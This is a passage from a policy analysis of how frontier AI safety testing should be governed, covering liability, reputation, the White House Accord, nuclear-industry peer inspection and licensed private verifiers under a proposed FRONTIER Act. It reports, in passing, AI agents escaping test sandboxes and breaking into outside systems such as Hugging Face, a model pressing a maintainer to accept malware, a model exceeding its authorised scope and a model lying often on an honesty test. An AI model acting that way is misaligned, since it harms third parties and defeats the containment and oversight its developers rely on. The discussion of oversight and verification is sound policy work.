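The recommendation has also changed as the model developed. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), a plain-language account of an earlier version, reports that the same three economists then favoured mandatory testing combined with limited liability. They worried that testing every product would be like repeating a clinical trial because an aspirin had changed colour. The 2026 version relies on the regulator's approval alone. Guerreiro and colleagues report that Joshua Gans (2025) reaches a different conclusion, that unrestricted taxes set in advance can achieve the best outcome. They attribute the difference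 to the private beliefs in their own model.

They also describe charging for damage as the better policy when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce payment. The case for charging is weaker when harm is hard to measure or to trace to one developer. These conditions overlap with those in the economist Steven Shavell's comparison of liability with regulation.

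### Safety tests also benefit outsiders

Some spillovers are good. OpenAI's tests exposed a flaw in JFrog's software, and OpenAI reported it to JFrog, which could then protect its other customers. A published account of how agents escaped one developer's sandbox lets rivals check their own sandboxes. The developer that paid for the test gets nothing in return for most of these benefits, so it has too little reason to run tests that mainly help others.

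In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI safety as a whole. A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from using, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Companies tend to provide too little of such goods because each pays the full cost of what it provides but gets only part of the benefit, and each can hope to benefit from what the others spend without paying itself.

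Test results become a public good only when they are published. While a developer keeps them secret, they are closer to what economists call a club good, which many people could use at no extra cost but the owner can stop them from using. Publishing everything would carry risks, though. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety work can also advance what AI systems can do, so sharing it may spread dangerous capabilities. For example, a detailed record of a successful hacking test could help attackers as well as defenders. Sharing such results within a restricted group may be better than either keeping them secret or publishing them.

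Because of these benefits, a rule can do harm by discouraging tests. In the invented example, suppose the test is worth $1 million to the developer and $3 million to everyone else, because the developer will share what it learns. With no rule, the developer runs the test. The benefits are $4 million and the expected harm is $2 million, so society comes out $2 million ahead. If a regulator requires the extra containment and the test still goes ahead, society comes out $2.8 million ahead. But the containment and the developer's share of the remaining risk cost the developer $1.04 million, slightly more than the test is worth to it, so it cancels the test and society gets nothing.

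The containment was worth its cost in both cases. The rule backfired because it made the developer pay for the risks of testing without rewarding it for the benefits. A government could avoid this by making the test compulsory before release, or by paying part of the cost. Either would weaken the objection that safety rules reduce safety testing, although a compulsory test could still delay a useful product.

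### When private pressures are enough

Companies often protect outsiders without a regulator making them. Four pressures might lead a developer to do so, and each works better for some victims than for others.

A developer whose model breaks into another company gets bad publicity, which could cost it far more than any fine. The best evidence on this comes from other industries. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) examines how share prices moved when British authorities announced penalties against listed companies between 2001 and January 2011. The authorities normally said nothing until they had finished investigating and set the penalty, and private lawsuits rarely followed, so investors learned everything at once. This made the effect of each announcement unusually easy to isolate. The study also excluded cases in which the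 news had leaked.

On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. But it occurred only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. When the victims were third parties who did not trade with the company, the announcement had no effect on the share price. Armour and colleagues' explanation is that customers who learn that a company cheats its customers will demand better terms or leave, but they have less reason to do so if it has harmed strangers.

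Studies of pollution have found similar results. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant loss of reputation on average. A column on the economics website VoxEU about the British study concludes that penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties.

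Hugging Face and the other organisations whose systems the models entered were outsiders to the tests, so this evidence counts against relying on reputation to protect them. But while a factory's pollution of a river is little guide to the quality of its goods, a model that breaks into a stranger's servers might do the same to a customer's. Reputation may therefore protect outsiders better in AI than in banking or heavy industry, though none of these studies tests that. It can work only if people hear about the breach, and Google confirmed its break-ins only after a newspaper asked.

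**Customers.** Buyers can refuse to pay for a product that might hurt them. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the more harm users expect to themselves, the less the developer can charge, but their fears about harm to others don't affect the price. If users overlook even the harm to themselves, the price doesn't restrain the developer at all. So customers restrain a developer most when they understand the risk and would bear it themselves. A business that stores its own data with a developer can insist on strong containment in the contract, but it has less reason to bargain for the safety of a company it has never heard of.

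**Bargaining.** The economist Ronald Coase argued that the people affected by an externality can sometimes settle the matter between themselves. In the invented example, the extra containment would save outsiders $1.44 million but cost the developer $640,000 more than the developer would gain from it. If outsiders paid the developer any amount between those two figures to add the containment, both sides would be better off. The developer could instead pay people for permission to expose them to a risk, which may seem fairer than having potential victims pay for their own protection.

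Either arrangement requires the parties to find each other beforehand. A developer can realistically do this with its testing contractor, or with a cloud company that agrees to host a dangerous experiment. It was not realistic for OpenAI and Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not expect its agents to go there. When a model could go to any of millions of targets, the developer does not know which of them to bargain with.

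Companies that expect to do business again have a reason to treat each other well. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, which could in principle have refused to serve it. Such retaliation works when the victim knows who caused the harm and has something the developer wants. The volunteer or employee who maintains a piece of software usually has neither advantage. In the British test, the maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept malware was dealing with invented identities.

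These pressures give the most protection to a developer's customers, suppliers and partners. Unconnected outsiders have to rely mainly on the developer's concern for its reputation, and the evidence suggests that this protects them only weakly. Wehrly infers that legal penalties must provide more of the deterrence when reputational penalties are smaller.

### Competition between developers

Competition can lower care even when a developer pays for all the harm it causes. Suppose the developer in the example now bears the full $100 million and judges the risk correctly. The extra containment is worth $1.8 million to the developer and costs $1 million, so the developer buys it. But if installing the containment also delays its next model, and it loses $2 million in sales to a rival as a result, the total cost rises to $3 million. The developer then declines the containment because it costs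 more than it is worth to the developer.

For society, most of that $2 million isn't a loss. If the rival's product is as good and as safe, customers are served just as well and the money goes to a different company. The containment still costs society about $1 million and prevents $1.8 million of harm. Making developers pay for damage does not remove their reluctance, which no longer comes from ignoring the damage. A rule that applies to every rival works better, since all of them face the same delay and none falls behind the others. But if customers would suffer from getting the product later, a regulator should count that as a cost to society.

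OpenAI acknowledges competitive pressure in its own framework, which lets the company relax its requirements in response to a less careful competitor. But OpenAI paused training in September, which shows that this pressure isn't always decisive. The risk would also remain without the pressure, given the incident in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

Competition might even increase care if customers could compare developers' safety records and preferred the safest. But customers would need reliable information to do this. The economists Callander and Li (2024), whose work Guerreiro and colleagues summarise, found that when companies know more than the regulator about a technology's effects, stronger competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from them.

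The same problem exists between countries. Blomquist and colleagues warn that powerful states acting alone may set off further racing, even though each has some interest in safety for its own sake. A national rule holds domestic rivals to the same standard, but they still compete with foreign developers, who may be able to test faster and with less containment.

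## The case for self-governance with disclosure

Supporters of self-governance doubt that any government yet understands safety tests well enough to set useful public limits on testing. A developer has observed its model throughout training and has the logs, while officials have to start with what the company provides. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal commentary, adds that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. Some critics partly agree. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, presents evidence from the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks broken safety promises, but accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead.

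Developers can also change a test much faster than public bodies can change a law or regulation. In July, OpenAI repaired its package service and resumed testing within about two days. But its agents soon escaped again, so the quick repair was of little use without a check that it had worked.

Another argument is that penalties discourage candour. A developer that expects a fine or a ban whenever a test uncovers something dangerous has a reason to look less hard. Anthropic faced similar pressure under its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which would have forced it to slow down if a model crossed certain thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. A legal penalty for the same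 finding would presumably create at least as much pressure as this self-imposed rule.

The candour argument is strongest for faults that only the developer can find. No outsider could have searched Anthropic's old test runs for break-ins without the company's help. The argument is weaker where victims can detect the harm themselves, as Hugging Face did. A law could also punish a company for hiding a failure but not for finding one. The worry about candour is therefore a much stronger reason to design penalties carefully than to have none.

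Some supporters worry more about competition. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection. He has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). At a White House meeting, President Trump favored "tremendous self-policing" instead, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a commercial case for self-governance at the same meeting, saying that "Safety is how trust is earned." A company needs its customers' trust, but the share-price studies in the previous section suggest that this need gives much less protection to people who aren't its customers.

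Few developers claim that self-governance is enough on its own. In 2024, Anthropic called its own framework insufficient because it relied on the decisions of a single private company, and it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues that political institutions are too slow and that government needs to move faster. The Decoder reports that the essay calls for mandatory third-party testing and an agency that could block or withdraw a model. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". The case for relying mainly on the companies now comes more from the White House and its allies than from the companies themselves.

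### How the voluntary regime works

The regime depends on outsiders comparing what a company promised in its safety framework with what it reports. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers told governments that they would maintain such frameworks and follow them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Gallagher cites, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

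The main report is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model. It describes the tests the company ran, the results and the safeguards it applied. If the card and the framework don't match, researchers, journalists and customers can ask why. Laws passed in California and New York require companies to publish a framework and follow it, and a European code places the same obligation on developers that choose to sign it. But the companies still write most of the content and check their own compliance.

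Developers also share unpublished information with one another, including through the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its member companies agreed in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. A company that found a containment fault could warn every other member this way, and companies may speak more freely in private than in public. However, outsiders can't judge how well the exchange works because it is private.

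The newest element is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within the company and has access close to an employee's. Amodei pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match him. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to get this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot release all the evidence, because some of it could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

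### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the commitments in full. Each company agrees to:

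1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems;
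3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee these teams, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agree to meet and set standards. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

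The Accord has no legal force, though Trump described it as "morally binding". National Law Review notes that it provides for no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. It also doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone has to publish the results. The first commitment addresses the kind of break-in that occurred in 2026, but none of the four covers telling the owner of a system that a model has entered it.

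The signatories agreed to deadlines two months later, after meeting US officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. It is too early to know whether they will meet these deadlines.

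The promises could still have legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the agency could punish developers for breaking a public commitment. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes this combination because companies remain free to choose their auditors while the government keeps some power over bad actors. It also notes that nobody has said who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a good audit would protect the company from legal action. Enforcement may also lead companies to promise less, because precise promises are easier to break than vague ones.

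### Pauses, delays and candid reports

Developers have sometimes made large sacrifices without a legal order. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed its wider development work and stopped work on Astra for a time, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. It paused training again in September. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

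The GPT-6.1 decision is the best evidence for self-governance, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had the model. The two training pauses came only after containment had failed, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Outsiders could do little to check that judgement.

Some of the incident reports are candid too. OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face attack disclosed that its own staff had seen alerts and misread them. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the public might otherwise never have linked to it. But journalists had already reported part of OpenAI's story. On the day of the Accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Developers were under intense public and political scrutiny throughout this period, so their conduct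 may not be a good guide to how they would act under less scrutiny.

### Promises that companies dropped or reinterpreted

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is a serious reason, since a pause by one careful developer may hand the lead to a less careful one. But a promise that lapses under competition protects outsiders least when companies are most tempted to cut corners. OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception for competitive pressure. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because it bound Anthropic alone, which is an argument for binding all developers.

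Anthropic had also separated its voluntary commitments from its legal ones. Shortly before California's law took effect, the company published a second, much thinner document to comply. According to Gallagher, this document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic was free to change.

Other developers kept their frameworks but disputed what the frameworks required. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, was the company's first model classified as having High cyber ability, which should have triggered safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also act on their own over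 long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text.

Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that Google had also run additional ones. xAI's framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week after publishing this limit, xAI released a model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

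In all three cases, disclosure helped outsiders notice the discrepancy, and xAI's numerical limit was the easiest to check. But no independent body could settle the dispute before the model went on sale.

Gallagher selected these cases because they went badly, so they can't show how often developers keep their word. Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure that more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments the Biden administration negotiated with developers in 2023 into a detailed rubric and graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. On the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also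 have scored zero. The study therefore measures how far the public can verify the promises, rather than whether the companies kept them.

### The nuclear industry's experience

The American nuclear industry is the best-known example of companies policing one another with some success. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

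INPO relies on disclosure to peers instead of the public. This supports the argument about candour, because plant staff can speak more openly to inspectors who will keep the report private. American plants became more reliable after 1979, but the government tightened its own rules during the same years, so INPO's contribution is hard to isolate.

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained INPO's influence in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). A serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against every nuclear company, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. There were few enough companies that they could watch one another. Most also sold electricity in separate territories, so they could help a weak operator without losing customers to it.

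INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant. That backing mattered at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose management INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In 1987, the commission ordered the plant to close after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

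AI most resembles the nuclear industry in its small number of companies, at least in the United States, where the Accord's six signatories account for most frontier development. But unlike a nuclear plant operator, a new AI developer doesn't need a licence. The Cato Institute points out that the Accord doesn't specify what would happen if a new frontier company declined to follow it. The Accord also doesn't cover foreign developers.

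AI companies only partly share a reputation. The FTC is investigating several of them, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A bad accident would probably hurt the whole industry. But developers compete for the same customers, so one can gain from a rival's accident. Competition law also makes it harder for them to cooperate. Holland & Knight warns that an agreement among developers to slow down could look like a pact between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

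The largest difference from the nuclear industry is the regulator. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets the US government examine frontier models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size. The federal government has blunter tools, such as the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which Cato describes as a de facto market ban. Cato objects that powers without clear limits invite abuse. Such powers are also a poor substitute for the nuclear regulator, because a company can't tell in advance what conduct would trigger them.

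For now, the prospect of new laws puts some of the pressure on developers that a regulator would. Democrats will take control of Congress in 2027, and AP reports that the leading proposals include continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. Lawmakers have not agreed on which of these to pass, or on whether federal rules should displace state ones. Developers may take the threat of legislation seriously for a while, but it will weaken if Congress keeps failing to act.

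## The case for private verifiers licensed by government

The nuclear industry's private inspectors had the most influence when a public regulator backed them. Supporters of licensed verifiers want a law to create a similar partnership for AI, with the verifiers competing for developers' business.

### Three versions of the idea

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this approach under the name "regulatory markets". She applied it to AI with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their version, the law requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, though they can switch from one to another. Government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and each private regulator works out how to achieve it.

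*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. AI developers could ask a private body, authorised and overseen by government, to certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or damage) over what users do with their models. Ball expects the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

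Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He adds that a private body between developers and government could pass safety information from one developer to another, since developers that exchange it directly may breach competition law. He would have this body examine the whole company rather than one model at a time, because developers now change their models almost weekly. It could then also examine internal models and research practices.

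An optional scheme is weak because the least careful developer can stay out. That developer would still face ordinary lawsuits, so its incentive to join depends on how much it fears them. Ball's liability shield also would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because no user had misused anything. Hugging Face would have kept any legal claim it had. A developer worried mainly about accidents in its own tests would therefore gain little by seeking certification.

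Ball hopes such a system will bring "a modicum of order" while advanced AI is arriving, though he does not expect it to control all AI development. He thinks a different arrangement may be needed after that period.

When he wrote the paper, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers. Fathom sponsored SB 813, a California bill. The 2025 version resembled his proposal in that certification was optional and would have helped developers defend themselves against claims for injury or property damage. The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, reports that the bill failed, but according to a press report from September 2026, it was signed into law. Even if it was signed, the law is too new to have produced any record of licensed verifiers at work. AB 1405, a more modest California bill, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct,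 without requiring the state to approve their methods.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and finds that only Illinois requires outside audits. Virginia has a law about independent verification organizations, but the law imposes no requirements.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a House bill, is the most detailed federal plan for licensed verifiers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with two more members from each party on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, sponsor Erin Houchin cited the escape as the kind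 of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The bill makes participation compulsory for the largest developers and gives them no protection from lawsuits. It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly answers Ball's complaint that earlier thresholds missed "reasoning" models. These models gain much of their ability from that later training.

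A developer's duties then depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years. It moves to a higher tier only if it meets both thresholds, and each tier includes the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A public report on each new model it releases; incident reports |
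| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Meridian and Halden are two invented companies that have each trained a model above the threshold. Over three years, Meridian has earned $30 billion and spent $40 billion on AI development. It is a very large developer and has every duty in the table. Halden is an independent research company that has spent $12 billion but earned only $40 million, because it has little to sell yet.

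Halden's spending would put it in the top tier, but its revenue is too low even for the middle one. It therefore doesn't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor or a verifier. If it keeps its model inside the company, it doesn't have to publish a report on the model either. If its revenue rose to $60 million, it would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but it would not need a licensed verifier until its revenue passed $5 billion.

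Scott Franklin, another sponsor, says the thresholds spare smaller innovators red tape. That makes sense for a start-up, but Halden has spent $12 billion. Revenue is also a poor guide to the danger of a test, since a model can break into a stranger's computers before it brings in any revenue. A spending threshold alone would cover Halden and still exempt most small companies.

The thresholds may also become less effective over time. The bill would let an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise them by regulation but not lower them. In 2025, Ball put improvements in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. If progress continues at anything near that pace, a developer could soon match the abilities of today's covered models with less computing power than the bill's minimum.

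### What auditors and verifiers would do

The yearly audit would determine whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. For example, an auditor would have had to take a position on OpenAI's dispute with its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the audit could come months after a model's release.

An audit of this kind is only as demanding as the developer's framework, so the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. A developer that significantly changed its framework would have 30 days to publish its reasons. The auditor wouldn't need a licence, but the auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

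A licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough to control catastrophic risk. To get a licence, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate.

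The verifier's work would then follow a timetable:

1. At least every six months, it sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the corrections needed.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes what it has done or plans to do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

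The verifier would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not delay or soften it before the government saw it. OpenAI had much more control over the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. The verifier would have a right to the staff, systems and unredacted records it needed, and would have to report any material limit on its access. Its work would also cover models that the developer used only internally.

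The verifier could not veto a release. The bill would fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its reports. The bill doesn't list refusing to make a recommended correction as a violation. However, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when correction is mandatory, and much of the verifier's power would depend on those rules.

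The duty to hire a verifier would also not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first body with room for a client, so it would never begin if no body qualified.

The bill gives its liability shield to the verifier. If a catastrophe involved a model that a licensed verifier had assessed, victims could sue the verifier only for deliberate misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. They would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and they could never recover property losses from the verifier.

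Verifiers are protected from lawsuits because a small testing organisation could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few would enter the business if one mistake could ruin them. But the threat of lawsuits is one of the main things that keeps auditors careful. Without it, almost all the pressure on a verifier must come from the Under Secretary, who could revoke its licence for departing from its plan, losing its independence, using obsolete methods or approving models that turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In the last case, a verifier would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

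### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The verifier would accept a developer's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from control.

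This could allow a developer to leave out a precaution that was well worth taking. In a version of the earlier invented containment example with every figure multiplied by a thousand, a model brings benefits of $4 billion and carries a 2% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, so the expected harm is $2 billion. The model passes because its benefits exceed that harm, even though the developer could have spent $1 billion on containment that prevented $1.8 billion of it. The bill's test is only whether the model does more good than harm overall. A better test would be whether any further precaution was worth its cost.

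It also adds up benefits and risks without regard to who receives them, so a model could pass even if customers and shareholders got most of the benefit while strangers bore most of the risk. The numbers would be hard to check, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of a rare disaster or the future benefits of a new model. An optimistic verifier could approve almost anything by assuming large enough benefits.

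The test, like OpenAI's own thresholds, would leave out most of the break-ins of 2026 because the damage was too small. A verifier could still object to weak containment if the same weakness might lead to a catastrophe, and better containment would then protect everyone. But the verifier would have no mandate to protect a company like Hugging Face from an ordinary break-in.

### Whether competition would improve verification

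Competition usually improves the qualities that buyers want and can recognise. A developer choosing a verifier may want technical skill, since competent testers waste less of its time and may find faults that would embarrass it later. It will also want a low price, little disruption and a favourable report. The public needs a verifier that finds dangerous faults, including those that delay a profitable release.

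Credit ratings show how these interests can diverge. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch took business from the two established agencies, those agencies' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting default. AI verifiers would be supervised more closely than the rating agencies were then, but they would face a similar temptation.

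Licensing is meant to remove this temptation by excluding verifiers whose standards are too low. To do this, officials must be able to tell a rigorous plan from one that only looks rigorous. They would need fewer specialists than an agency that tested every model itself, but they would still need some of the expertise whose scarcity is a main argument for using private verifiers.

Verifiers would also be difficult to compare, because the bill lets each applicant propose its own tests and measurements. If one verifier approved a developer's safeguards and another criticised a rival's, an outsider could not tell whether the safeguards differed or only the tests. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization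 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Common tests would make verifiers easier to compare, but they would leave less room for the experiments that competition is supposed to encourage.

Verifiers would also have few customers. If six developers qualified as very large and four verifiers served them, each verifier would have one or two clients on average. Losing one could put it out of business, so even an honest verifier would have reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated this, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

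Competition among verifiers seems likely to lower costs and produce new testing methods. The evidence that it would make them stricter is much weaker, and that part of the case depends on government supervision.

### Judging a verifier when disasters are rare

Supervisors need some way to know when a verifier is doing badly. Suppose a careful verifier leaves its client with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless one leaves a 3% chance (both figures are invented). Over ten years, the careful verifier has about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with about 74% for the careless one.

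An official who started with no idea which of two verifiers was careful and which was careless would be only 55% confident, after ten years without a disaster, that a given verifier was the careful one. If each verifier had five clients, ten such years would raise that to about 73%. Waiting for disasters is therefore a very slow way to find bad verifiers, and it also means suffering the damage from the disaster that exposes one.

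The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American brokerage firms, shows what makes a private regulator easier to supervise. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

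FINRA oversees thousands of firms, and much of the misconduct it deals with is common and leaves evidence. Customers complain about unexplained losses, and trading records show what their brokers did. If FINRA ignored a type of fraud, complaints would accumulate and the SEC could investigate. A verifier of frontier AI, by contrast, would have a handful of clients, and the disaster it was hired to prevent might never happen.

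Even in finance, a well-concealed fraud can escape both private and public oversight. Bernard Madoff ran an investment fraud for many years before it collapsed in December 2008. FINRA and its predecessor examined his brokerage but had no authority over his investment advice business, and the SEC investigated him without discovering the fraud. A second supervisor adds little protection if both supervisors rely on records that the wrongdoer controls.

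FINRA is also an imperfect precedent for a market in verifiers, because brokerage firms can't leave it for a rival. It supports the idea that a private body can do useful regulatory work under public supervision, but provides no evidence that such bodies improve when they compete.

Officials could look for a verifier's mistakes before they led to a disaster. The House of Representatives text allows the Under Secretary to order extra assessments to reproduce or validate earlier findings. A second verifier could repeat the first one's tests, and a large difference between the results would show that at least one had made a mistake. The government could also give verifiers a model with faults that only the government knew about and count how many they found, much as medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents the organiser already knows. Near misses would also provide evidence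 of a verifier's reliability, for example if a model escaped from a test that the verifier had judged secure but did no damage.

These checks would cost money and require access to the models, and repeating a dangerous test could create new risks for outsiders. But they would provide far more information than years without a disaster. They would also let verifiers compete usefully, on how many planted faults they found.

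### The government's emergency powers

Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power would cover every frontier developer, including Halden, but Halden would have no verifier to make the referral.

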